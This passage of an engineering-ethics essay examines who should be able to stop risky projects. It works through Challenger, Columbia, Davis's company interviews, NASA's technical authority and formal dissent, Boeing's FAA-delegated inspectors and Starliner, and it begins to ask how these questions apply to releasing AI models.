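If any engineer could have stopped a launch without being overruled, all twelve launches would have been stopped. Objections that come before every launch also don't help distinguish dangerous launches from safe ones. In the formula, h and f are both 100%, so the stopped launches are exactly as dangerous as launches in general. Lynch and Kline criticize writers who have treated Mark's story as more evidence that NASA ignored its engineers. They say these writers have not considered the paralysis that would follow if nobody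 could overturn an engineer's judgment, however good the counterargument. They think people who want engineers to have a veto have to count the harmless flights it would cancel.

They are right about a veto for every individual engineer. But Thiokol's recommendation on 27 January was the formal advice of the company that had built the motor, not the worry of one engineer among thousands. Suppose again that 1% of launches would fail, and that a supplier formally objects to 40% of those and 2% of the rest. Giving the supplier a veto would prevent half as many disasters as in the first example, but it would stop only 2.4% of launches. About one in six of the stopped launches would have failed, so the veto would be worthwhile if a disaster were more than six times as bad as a delay.

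NASA could also adopt a milder rule than a veto, under which a serious objection delays a launch until the people who want to go have answered it. Managers could still overrule an engineer who was plainly mistaken, but the launch would wait if neither side could win the argument. On 27 January the executives' point about erosion did not answer Boisjoly's worry about timing, so under this rule the launch would have waited.

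The case for the default is that NASA could make up for a needless delay by launching later, but could not undo the deaths of the crew. The people who want to proceed also usually have more money and authority to get the missing evidence, so it makes sense for them to bear the burden of proof.

This argument is weaker when waiting is dangerous too. Once *Columbia* was in orbit with a damaged wing, NASA could not keep the crew safe by doing nothing. The cautious choice was to get the pictures the engineers wanted. Similarly, a hospital that refuses to switch on a backup generator until someone proves it safe may kill its patients. The default should favor an option that leaves people out of danger, but sometimes no such option exists.

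People can also appear to satisfy a default by changing what counts as an answer. Feynman found an example in the history of the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule seems to have been that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified. After some turbine blades cracked, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Defenders of the new limit said that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke. They may have been right that cracks grew slowly enough for a safe flight. But Feynman thought launch schedule pressure was loosening the criteria, through arguments that often looked logical. For a default to work, people have to agree on the standard before they know which answer they need.

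### Who had agreed to the risk?

The officials with the final say on the *Challenger* launch had not heard of Thiokol's objections, so the launch is a poor example of managers choosing to take a risk that engineers thought too high.

The Challenger crew did not get to decide how much risk was acceptable. Feynman thought that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and he was especially critical of NASA for encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the crew, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher. Feynman did not doubt her courage, and he thought she understood the danger better than NASA's managers would have people believe. Even so, NASA should not have left her to work out the risk for herself.

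A general warning that spaceflight is dangerous would not have been enough for informed consent. An astronaut might accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying to go into space, but refuse a 1 in 8 chance on a cold day if launching later in the week would be much safer. She could make that choice only if someone told her about the cold, the O-rings, and the disagreement between the engineers and the executives. Her agreement would also mean little unless she could refuse without losing her place on later flights.

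Consent can't always decide what risk is acceptable. A rocket may endanger thousands of people on the ground, and it could never launch if each of them had to agree. Someone who answers to them has to decide on their behalf, and needs honest information to do so. Feynman said that NASA owed this information to the citizens who paid for the shuttle. An engineer also doesn't have to approve a machine that she thinks falls below her profession's minimum standard, even if the people at risk consent. But seven identifiable people, none of them Lund's engineers or Mason's executives, were going to be on board. They should have heard the engineers' warning, and the launch should have needed their consent.

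## How do engineers and managers settle disagreements in ordinary companies?

Most of what people know about disputes between engineers and managers comes from disasters like *Challenger*. Davis thinks this is misleading, because nobody reports it when a manager overrules an engineer and turns out to be right. An overly cautious engineer may cost a company a lot of money, but that rarely causes a scandal. So Davis and several colleagues interviewed sixty engineers and managers at ten companies in the Chicago area about how they ordinarily settled technical disagreements. He published the full results in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 1997 and reprinted them in *Thinking Like an Engineer*.

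Davis and his fellow researchers wanted to know whether other organizations had the gap that Feynman had found at NASA between engineers' and managers' estimates of risk. A manager working on the shuttle's main engines had told Feynman that he and his engineers agreed, since he had trained as an engineer too, but their estimates were far apart. Feynman found no such gap among those working on the shuttle's electronics, so Davis suspected that the gap came from particular working practices, which companies could change.

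### Sixty interviews

The group approached only companies where it had a connection. Executives from two of the ten companies studied, Motorola and Fel-Pro, sat on its panel. The Hitachi Foundation of America paid for the study, which included Hitachi Automotive Products. The smallest company employed four engineers and the largest more than ten thousand. One was a construction company and the rest were manufacturers.

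Davis had expected companies with a bad conscience to refuse, but all ten agreed to take part, and none asked to control what he published. Each company chose which employees the researchers interviewed, largely by who was free that day. The interviews lasted about ninety minutes, and the researchers took notes instead of recording them. They asked how the company made engineering decisions, whether people withheld technical information, and on which issues an engineer should have the last word. They also asked engineers whether they had ever felt the company was sacrificing safety or quality.

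Davis says this way of choosing companies may have favored good ones. About a third of his interviewees had worked for another employer, which gave him some secondhand evidence about worse companies.

The group had expected companies to work something like an army, with engineers laying out the options and managers choosing. Some interviewees first described their company that way, then contradicted themselves. One manager said that managers nearly always made the decisions, but added that a manager would seldom, if ever, overrule an engineer who had a good case. Davis eventually compared the companies to universities, where professors officially only advise but expect administrators to take their advice.

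### Three kinds of company

Davis sorted companies by what they cared about most:

| Kind of company | What comes first | Quality | Cost and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-oriented (four visited) | Safety, then quality | The company sets its own standard and turns away customers who want to exceed a product's limits | Count once the product meets the standard |
| Customer-oriented (six visited) | Safety, then the customer's satisfaction | As high as the customer wants or will accept | Weighed against quality |
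| Finance-oriented (none visited) | Numbers such as gross profit | A means to better numbers | Success means units out the door |

The categories are rough. Davis hesitated over how to classify two customer-oriented companies because a big customer was pressing them so hard for quality that they seemed unsure whether they valued quality for its own sake.

Davis based the finance-oriented type on people's memories of former employers. One described the attitude as "we get by with what the customer cannot detect". A manager recalled, with obvious pain, being asked to adjust test results so that a product would appear to meet the customer's specifications. This is the weakest part of the typology, because people may remember a job they left more harshly than it deserves. Davis also does not say where such companies rank safety.

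The other two kinds of company differ over quality. Suppose a cheaper material would make a part less durable, but the part would still outlast its machine. People at an engineer-oriented company would probably treat this as a question about what quality means. People at a customer-oriented company would see a conflict between engineering standards and a cheaper product for the customer, even if they chose the same material. A manager at one customer-oriented company said that when time conflicted with quality, "you have to decide which hat to wear". Mason used the same figure of speech at Thiokol, but this manager was talking about quality and deadlines, which his company ranked below safety.

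### Who had the last word?

At both kinds of company that Davis visited, engineers and managers tried to reach agreement and would do almost anything to avoid overruling each other. A manager who disliked a recommendation because of its cost would explain the problem to the engineer, then try to persuade him or find a compromise. Engineers and managers assumed that technical disagreements were about facts, and that if competent people with the same information still disagreed, they needed more information. Except in an emergency, they thought it better to wait than to make a bad decision. One engineer said that if his boss's reasons did not convince him, "there's no standoff; we just go out and test".

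This practice resembles a rule that a serious objection delays a launch until someone answers it, but these companies followed it out of habit. When two people could not agree, they brought in others who knew about the problem, and nobody seemed to resent it. Going over a manager's head through a formal open-door policy could cause bad feeling. People used those policies mostly for complaints about personnel.

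Many engineers at the customer-oriented companies said they should have the last word on safety, but did not claim it on anything else. Managers agreed. One thought it was fine to overrule an engineer on a business issue, but not on safety or exposure to dangerous materials. One engineer complained that his company sacrificed quality to get products out the door, but said he had never felt it was sacrificing safety.

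These answers suggest that engineers had an informal veto on safety, but Davis does not count the safety disputes or say how often managers overruled engineers in them. The interviewers asked who should have the last word, and a manager could sincerely answer "the engineer" without ever having had to give up anything important by deferring to one. Few managers would tell a visitor interested in ethics that they overruled engineers on safety. The engineers' answers are better evidence because they complained freely about deadlines, quality and secrecy, and would probably have complained about safety too if managers had often ignored them on it.

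An informal veto also covers only what people agree to call a safety issue. A manufacturer of motors for pleasure boats asked one engineer-oriented company for a part that would outlast its engine in normal use but wear out quickly at full power. The engineer in charge recommended refusing, because company policy was to make parts that outlasted the engine however people used it. After much argument, his superior decided to make the part, reasoning that a failed motor would endanger nobody and that pleasure boats never ran at full power for long. The company warned the customer in writing. A few years later, a maker of towboats and pleasure boats bought the motor manufacturer and put the engine in its towboats, where the part failed after a few hundred hours of towing.

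Everyone who told Davis this story, engineer or manager, treated it as a mistake the company should learn from. Davis tells it to show how openly such a company handles bad news. But it also shows a manager deciding that a dispute was not about safety because of an assumption, later proved false, about how people would use the product. Davis mentions complaints but no injuries, though a boat that loses its engine while towing another vessel could be in danger.

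The interviews give only mixed support to Davis's argument that engineers owe it to one another to follow their profession's code. Nobody interviewed at the ten companies mentioned a professional code as a guide to decisions. One engineer said he had learned to care about safety and quality in his professional training, but most who could explain their concern for these attributed it to their company's norms and specification books. If they were right, an engineer's commitment to safety may depend a good deal on her employer, and may weaken if the employer loosens its specifications.

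### Company B

Davis found a serious breakdown at one company, a large customer-oriented manufacturer he calls Company B. Like other companies in the study, it usually worked by consensus and held frequent review meetings. But it gave managers better benefits than engineers and assigned offices differently to the two groups. One engineer said the groups were "in separate camps".

Nearly all of Company B's engineers thought that managers withheld technical information from them, but all the managers denied it. Davis attributes the disagreement to the managers' narrower idea of what engineers needed to know. For example, the managers did not consider costs technical information, while the engineers thought they needed to know costs to design anything properly.

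Senior managers at Company B also interfered in design details. One engineer described a seal that his manager insisted should work, although it did not. People then began asking how much leakage they could accept instead of whether the seal worked. Thiokol's engineers had done much the same with eroded O-rings, but the engineer at Company B blamed his managers.

Company B had staked much of its future on a new technology. The engineers often brought up the risks, but the experienced managers never mentioned the project, and one denied that the company took risks. Management had hired a motivational consultant, whom Davis calls "Doctor Feel-Good". One engineer said the consultant's program made engineers feel out of step when they reported that something would not work.

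The danger was to the company's finances, and nobody yet knew whether the engineers were right. But a few outsiders with a list of questions had found a disagreement that senior managers might not have known about. Davis recommends that companies check for such disagreements by using outside interviewers or by having senior managers ask small groups of engineers about problems.

### Getting bad news to the top

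That is one of Davis's nine recommendations, and several of the others are also meant to help bad news reach people who can act on it. He thinks companies should make it normal to bring other experts into a technical dispute. They should also soften the distinction between engineers and managers, for example by letting an engineer rise as high as a manager without becoming one. This is consistent with his blaming Lund for thinking like a manager, because a company can give the two groups equal status and still expect engineers to defend engineering standards. Managers at the customer-oriented companies wanted their engineers to defend those standards, and one said an engineer should "go to the mat" over quality.

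Davis's most concrete proposal is an independent review modeled on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at Amoco Chemical. After a department had finished the plans for a new installation and obtained funding, a team of experienced engineers who had not worked on the design spent one to four months looking for flaws. They might make several hundred recommendations. A second team, which shared only one member with the first, had to answer each recommendation and justify any rejection in writing. The company kept the recommendations and answers at its head office.

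The procedure worked less well for plants that were already running, because its recommendations ended up on an engineer's desk with his ordinary work orders. Several Amoco managers said that a HAZOP study at the design stage would have prevented the disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Davis thinks they may be right, but he suspects that if the company had begun using the procedure only after building the plant, the recommendations might still have been waiting on a busy engineer's desk when the gas escaped.

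Requiring consensus has a similar weakness. In a note, Davis suggests that engineering and management decisions may overlap too much for companies to divide them, and that companies could instead require the two groups to agree. This would avoid the arguments over whose decision it is that arise under Harris and colleagues' test. A failure to agree would keep a shuttle on the ground, but it would also leave a plant running when engineers want to shut it down for repairs and managers refuse.

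### Selling a dangerous grill

Even an engineer who makes the final decision on safety has to make other people understand the danger. In *A Study of Risk Communication in Engineering and Management Curricula*, Hoffman, Shooter and colleagues (2002) tested how well students at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania could do this. They disguised the decision to launch *Challenger* as a story about Redi-Grill, a fictional Atlanta company that sold outdoor propane grills to large campuses. A valve seal could fail in cold weather and cause an explosion, and the company was about to sell its first northern system to Bucknell.

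Thirty-three senior engineering students, in nine teams, received data modeled on the shuttle's 24 earlier flights. They had 80 minutes to prepare slides meant to persuade their managers to stop selling the grill. Forty-three management students, in eleven groups, then read the slides and decided what to do about the contract. They also received a memo from the chief executive about a new competitor and the company's need to grow, but they did not see the data or meet the engineers.

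The memo had given the groups a commercial reason to go ahead, but nine of the eleven canceled the contract. One accepted it on condition that the company improve the seal immediately. The other wanted to renegotiate and tell the university that the product needed changes.

All nine engineering teams explained that cold made the seal more likely to fail, but three never said what might happen if it did. Ten of the eleven management groups considered the consequences anyway, and some complained that the engineers had not discussed them. Afterward, the engineering students generally felt that their data had needed no explanation. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that engineers need to explain both how likely a failure is and what its consequences would be.

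A clear explanation of the danger did not always determine the decision. The managers who accepted the contract on condition of a better seal had received one of the fuller accounts, but they based their decision on the company's need for business.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether engineers put safety first, because the researchers had told them to argue against the sale. The management students also had an unusual reason to be careful, since the grills were going to their own campus. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that a luxury product probably put too little pressure on the students. Every management group saw an engineering presentation before deciding, so nobody can tell how much difference the slides made.

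Still, Davis noticed a similar failure to state the consequences on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Boisjoly gave accurate warnings in what Davis calls the "bloodless language" of engineers, but never said that the decision could kill seven people. Davis wonders whether saying so might have changed the outcome. Everyone in the room knew the shuttle carried a crew, but the management students could also have guessed that an exploding grill might hurt someone, and some still wanted the engineers to say it.

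### Was the launch a breakdown of normal practice?

If the ten companies were typical, Mason departed from ordinary practice when he polled only the executives. People at those companies would have taken Boisjoly's and Thompson's continued objections as a reason to get more information, or at least to wait for a warmer day. Hardy's refusal to launch if Thiokol objected would have seemed normal to them.

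But the study may not support this comparison, because at the large companies Davis interviewed nobody above middle management, whereas Mason and Lund were a senior vice president and a vice president. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall described corporate managers for whom pleasing the boss mattered most and technical knowledge seemed hardly to matter. Davis found little of this, and suggests that he may have visited better companies or that such behavior may begin above the engineering departments. One group leader told him that managers' engineering values became corrupted as they rose, but could not think of an example.

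More recent evidence from Boeing is less reassuring. Koenig (2024) reported that a panel of aviation and government experts had found a "disconnect" between the company's senior management and its workers on safety. Employees who check its planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Few of the engineers Davis interviewed expressed this fear. Congress ordered the Boeing review, while Davis's companies all agreed to take part, so the review probably overstates the problem in ordinary companies and Davis's study understates it. Davis's interviews are also more than thirty years old, as he was presenting the results by January 1992.

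Even at a company that works as Davis describes, requiring consensus protects people only when someone objects. Vaughan found that Thiokol's engineers and managers had repeatedly agreed to fly with eroded O-rings, so a consensus rule would have allowed all those flights. The rule would have helped on 27 January, when the engineers did object. But at the companies Davis visited, only custom gave engineers the last word on safety, and at Thiokol, Mason needed nobody's permission to leave the engineers out of the vote.

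## What happens when engineers get formal power to stop a project?

NASA gave its engineers a formal say over some decisions only after it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. Foam hit the shuttle's wing on 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds into the flight, and managers turned down the engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

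Thiokol could have stopped the *Challenger* launch by sticking to its advice to delay. The engineers who worried about *Columbia* had no such power. They needed managers to request pictures of the shuttle, which the managers could decline to do without anyone's approval.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the managers' lack of concern to earlier flights. Falling foam violated the shuttle's design specifications, but some may have come off on every mission. Foam had come off one part of the fuel tank, the left bipod ramp, on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a large piece from the ramp damaged part of a booster. Managers had initially classed every earlier loss from the ramp as an anomaly, but they gave this one a lower status. The deadline they set for dealing with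 it fell after the next launch, and they later postponed it until after *Columbia*'s. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

This was normalization of deviance, as with the O-rings, and engineers had taken part both times. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's safety system was too weak to analyze these risk assessments critically or intervene, so it ratified them. NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended after *Challenger*, but managers had since undone them.

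The board therefore recommended creating a technical authority outside the shuttle program and requiring managers to get its approval before waiving a technical requirement. Major General John Barry, a member of the board, explained later that year that one organization should not control cost, schedule, safety and waivers all at once. The board drew partly on SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, under which a program manager cannot waive a technical requirement without a thorough analysis. Fleet commanders sometimes can't send a submarine where they want it because the engineers have told them to fix something first.

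Barry thought a technical authority might have helped before *Columbia* took off. NASA's staff had sometimes justified exceptions with presentation slides instead of technical reports, and a more detailed analysis of the foam might have shown them how serious the problem was. But an independent engineer, though under less pressure to hurry, would have seen the same long series of safe landings that reassured everyone else, and could have made the same mistake.

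### Who is responsible for safety?

In October 2003 Barry presented the board's findings to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the US government's nuclear weapons sites. Its vice chairman, A. J. Eggenberger, did not understand why NASA should put this power outside the project. He thought a project needed its own strong engineering organization, and that the people who ran the project should be responsible for safety from top to bottom. If a separate body had to approve every exception, the project's engineers might send it all their hard questions and neglect their own work. He also said that the person at the top was not in charge unless they could say yes or no.

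Barry replied that a program manager could not hand over his responsibility for safety. The manager would still run the program from day to day, and many of his decisions would not involve a waiver. The technical authority would provide a second review of those that did. Barry admitted that his board had told NASA what to do but not how to do it, and that the change would take years and need support from NASA's leaders.

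This is a reasonable answer to the worry about neglected work, because an authority that rules only on exceptions leaves the project's engineers with most of their job. It is a weaker answer to the point about who is in charge, because if the technical authority and the program manager disagree, someone above them both has to decide, and that person may care about the schedule as much as the manager does.

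Mansfield, a member of the nuclear board, offered Barry some support. The Air Force, which used the Aerospace Corporation as an independent engineering organization for its launches, had a failure rate of about 2.9%, much lower than the commercial rate. NASA's program for unmanned rockets had an even lower rate. It also used independent engineers, whom it had taken from other parts of the agency and hidden from budget cutters. These figures suggest that independent review helps, but the launches may have differed in other ways, such as how much the customer was willing to spend.

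### How NASA's technical authority works

NASA changed its governance in 2005, and NASA (2013) traced both the technical authority and the agency's protection of dissenting opinions to the *Columbia* board's report. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a presentation for NASA engineers, describes the technical authorities as part of a system of checks and balances, in parallel with the managers who run programs and projects. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegates their authority to them. One group covers engineering, another safety and mission assurance, and a third health and medicine.

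According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), NASA also funds technical authorities independently of the programs and projects they oversee, so a project manager can't punish an authority by cutting their budget. But the organizations that technical authorities come from also supply projects with technical staff, so an authority may have to judge the work of close colleagues.

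NASA's technical authorities approve only some of a project's decisions. *Waiver Process*, a set of NASA slides from the system's early years, uses a pressure tank as an example. Suppose NASA requires every pressure tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project sets itself a stricter limit of 1.8. (These numbers are illustrative.) The project can switch from a composite tank to a metal one, or lower its limit to 1.5, without asking a technical authority. It needs a technical authority's approval to use a tank that withstands only 1.4 times its working pressure. The health and medical authority similarly assesses requests for relief from NASA's health and medical standards.

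NASA's rule is close to the one suggested by Harris and colleagues' valve example, but it also requires a named person to agree before anyone goes below the minimum standard.

Formal power to stop a project might have helped engineers on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Under the present rules, if McDonald was right about the motor's 40°F limit, launching in colder weather would have needed an exception from someone outside both Thiokol and the shuttle program. But he and Mulloy disagreed about what the limit applied to, so they would first have had to settle whether an exception was needed.

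An engineer who is not a technical authority can use a separate procedure, which NASA (2023) has called "formal dissent" since August 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains the earlier version, in which the engineer must think that a decision or action is wrong and that the matter is important enough for more senior managers to review. She must also specifically ask NASA to record her dissent and resolve it through the procedure. The technical authorities then help take it up the hierarchy, according to Hyde and colleagues. Because managers and technical authorities both get their power from the Administrator, the Administrator decides any dispute that nobody lower down can settle.

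A formal dissent gets an engineer a hearing but not a veto, so it avoids the paralysis that would have followed if any one of the engineers in Hans Mark's story could have stopped a launch. A formal dissent would also have let *Columbia*'s engineers challenge the managers' refusal to ask for pictures, though they would have had to act fast because the flight lasted only 16 days.

### Boeing's own inspectors

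Some Boeing employees act for the government agency that regulates their employer, which gives them a power that NASA's engineers lack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design and then certify each finished plane as safe to operate. Congress has allowed the FAA or its predecessors to delegate such work since the 1920s. Under the current arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing has a unit of more than 1,000 people who approve designs, witness tests and inspect planes on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these "unit members", but when they do this work, the law treats them as separate from the company and requires them to act independently of it.

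The FAA delegates partly because it can't know as much about new technology as the people who develop it. Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer who served on a panel that reviewed the arrangement, made this argument to the US Senate in April 2024 (transcript in Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*). He said the FAA does not need to employ the world's experts, but does need people who can understand what those experts tell them. De Luis had reason to be hard on Boeing, because his sister died in the second of the two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

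Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. In the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth described an internal memo that showed Boeing planning to play down MCAS to avoid scrutiny. She said that a unit member had approved the plan, and that the unit knew a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX planes but did not tell the FAA. If she was right, Boeing did not need to overrule its unit members in either case, because they did not use the power they had.

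Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020) reported that the FAA had accused at least four Boeing managers of pressuring or interfering with unit members at the company's South Carolina factory. Boeing replied that it would not tolerate undue pressure of any kind.

Congress ordered the expert panel's review after the crashes. The panel spent about a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and holding over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Its findings appeared in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

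By then Boeing had tried to protect its unit members. In 2021 it separated the people who administered the unit from the design engineers and the business side, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members with concerns. The panel thought the reorganization had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, especially through salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members said their bosses had treated them differently, or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA.

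De Luis told the senators that Boeing's employees had "a very real fear of retribution" if they held their ground. The panel did not count cases of retaliation, so its evidence is stronger on this fear than on how often Boeing retaliated. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, the company produced none.

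FAA staff told the FAA's panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, recalled an earlier whistleblower's account that FAA managers had overruled an FAA engineer about the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery. The FAA later grounded the 787 after its batteries caught fire.

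### What has changed at Boeing

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

A year later the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the panel was finishing its work. Most were quality control violations, but one involved a unit member who had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the applicable standards. A Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign off on the plane anyway so that the company could deliver it on time. The member had done what the arrangement required, but faced the kind of schedule pressure that critics of delegation would expect.

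The FAA has nevertheless given Boeing back some of the work it had taken away. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. The FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some finished planes again from 29 September that year, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) reported that its quality findings and Boeing's were comparable over eight months, and it let Boeing certify all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July 2026.

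Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing's inspections, but Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so it had good reason not to interfere with its inspectors. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a unit member who held up an important delivery under less scrutiny.

The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas. This takes some of the hardest decisions away from Boeing employees, but it requires the expertise that de Luis said the agency could not always have.

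### Starliner

Boeing also built Starliner, the capsule that carried NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and helium leaked from its propulsion system. NASA had to decide whether to bring the crew home in the capsule. As with *Columbia*, the spacecraft was already in orbit and engineers wanted more information, but this time NASA had technical authorities.

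NASA's technical authorities, along with staff from the space station program and flight operations, felt that their input was undervalued or ignored. Roberto (2026), a management professor, quotes NASA's investigators as finding that the managers' approach gave the impression that completing the mission mattered more than thoroughly assessing the risk to the crew. One person told the investigators that colleagues had asked, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Someone had to intervene to make sure that NASA analyzed more data before making a final decision.

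Some interviewees blamed habits from the shuttle program, where several of the managers had worked. The crew of a damaged shuttle often had nowhere to wait and no other vehicle to collect them, so managers got used to accepting some risk to bring the shuttle home. Wilmore and Williams could wait on the space station while NASA fired Starliner's thrusters in orbit and ran tests on the ground. NASA then flew the capsule back empty in September. According to Aerospace America, the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after a mission planned to last eight days.

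NASA's decision was not a mistake, even though the empty capsule landed safely and the crew might well have survived the trip. A wrong guess about the thrusters could have killed two people, while the safe alternative meant months of delay and a good deal of embarrassment for the agency.

Officials gave a calmer account at the time. When there were rumors of formal dissents during the summer, NASA said it had not yet made a decision that anyone could dissent from. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported that officials later described the decision as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, acknowledged only "some tension in the room", while people the investigators interviewed remembered yelling. Roulette, a Reuters reporter, quotes one official who said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams".

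Both accounts may be true, since people could have argued bitterly for weeks and then agreed once the tests were done. Stich had a reason to play down the arguments, and people who had felt ignored had a reason to stress them. If both accounts are true, NASA's formal dissent procedure did little for engineers during the weeks when they most needed it, because the procedure starts only after a decision, and managers can push toward one for a long time before making it.

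NASA's outside safety panel thought a formal declaration of a mishap or close call during the Starliner flight would have helped. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a news story, panel member Charlie Precourt says that because NASA never made one, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, when it published the investigators' findings.

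Eggenberger had warned in 2003 that somebody must clearly be in charge. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* attributes the confusion to overlapping roles at NASA's commercial crew program, its space station program and Boeing. So the technical authority neither caused nor prevented the problem Eggenberger feared. SpaceQ also reports that the system for bringing Starliner out of orbit had never had the backups NASA required. Nobody identified this until shortly before the crewed launch, so until then the technical authority could not have refused an exception, because nobody knew the project needed one.

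In a letter quoted by The Space Review, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman criticized the managers, writing that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and promising that leaders would be held accountable. The investigators made 61 recommendations to carry out before Starliner's next crewed flight (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Pay, rank and records

| | *Columbia*'s engineers | Boeing's unit members | NASA's technical authorities and Starliner |
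|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them? | The shuttle program and its contractors | Boeing | NASA, from outside the project's budget |
| Who can overrule them? | Shuttle managers | The FAA | More senior officials, up to the Administrator |
| Does a refusal go on record? | NASA had not yet set up its present procedure | The expert panel could not confirm that managers recorded the concerns they heard | A dissent does if the dissenter asks |
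| Did they use their power? | They had no formal power to use | Sometimes, as with the 737 MAX that a unit member found non-compliant | They objected, and NASA did more analysis, but officials reported no formal dissent |

Independent pay makes it safer for engineers to object, as the fears of Boeing's unit members suggest, but it does not make managers listen. NASA's technical authorities were not funded by the commercial crew program, and they still felt ignored until someone intervened.

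In every case, somebody could overrule the engineers. This is hard to avoid because engineers make mistakes and disagree with one another, but it matters a great deal whether the person who overrules them has heard their objection. The officials with the final say on the *Challenger* launch had not heard the engineers' objection. A written record helps, because a signed dissent is harder for a manager to leave out of an account than an argument in a meeting. It would also give outsiders some of the figures they need to judge whether a veto is worth the delays it causes.

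A required signature also lets an engineer stop a project by staying silent, which a right to dissent does not. Russell kept quiet during Thiokol's caucus, and a right to dissent would have done little for him because he would still have had to speak up against his superiors. If Thiokol had needed his signature to launch, he could have stopped the launch by doing nothing. Boeing's unit members have this power, since Boeing can't deliver a plane they are responsible for without their approval. This is also why someone in a hurry will press them to sign.

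## Does the distinction apply to the training and release of AI models?

Thiokol, NASA and Boeing employed engineers to judge machines against written specifications. AI companies employ people to do similar work, but it is less clear whether they are engineers or have good enough standards to judge by.

An AI model is a program that learns from examples. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers in it, called weights, until it predicts text or performs tasks well. The company that trained the model can then let its own staff use it, sell access to it, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Some of these decisions are safety-critical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced models, called frontier models, have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory procedures and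 are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Are AI developers engineers?

Davis doubts that even software engineers are engineers. In "Will Software Engineering Ever Be Engineering?", a 2011 column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he notes that engineering can mean tending engines, as train drivers do, or inventing useful things, which would also make engineers of architects, weekend inventors and whoever made the first club. He is more interested in engineering as a discipline that people have to learn, and as a profession. Engineers have to take courses about the material world, such as chemistry, and software engineers do not. Software engineers also have their own code of ethics.

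Davis thinks software engineers belong to a separate profession, not that they lack professional duties. He thinks their profession might someday merge with engineering because engineers now write so much software themselves.

He also served on the task force that wrote the software engineers' code, which two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted in the late 1990s. He points to a clause that requires software engineers to "moderate" the interests of employers, clients and users "with the public good". He says engineers have no duty to moderate; the safety-paramount rule requires them to put the public first.

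The full text of the code, printed in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* in Communications of the ACM, makes this difference look small. Its preamble makes the health, safety and welfare of the public the primary concern. Software engineers may approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe", which leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Managers may not ask a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns. Under rules like these, Mason could not have asked Lund to approve a launch that Lund had no good reason to think safe, whether Lund was acting as an engineer or a manager.

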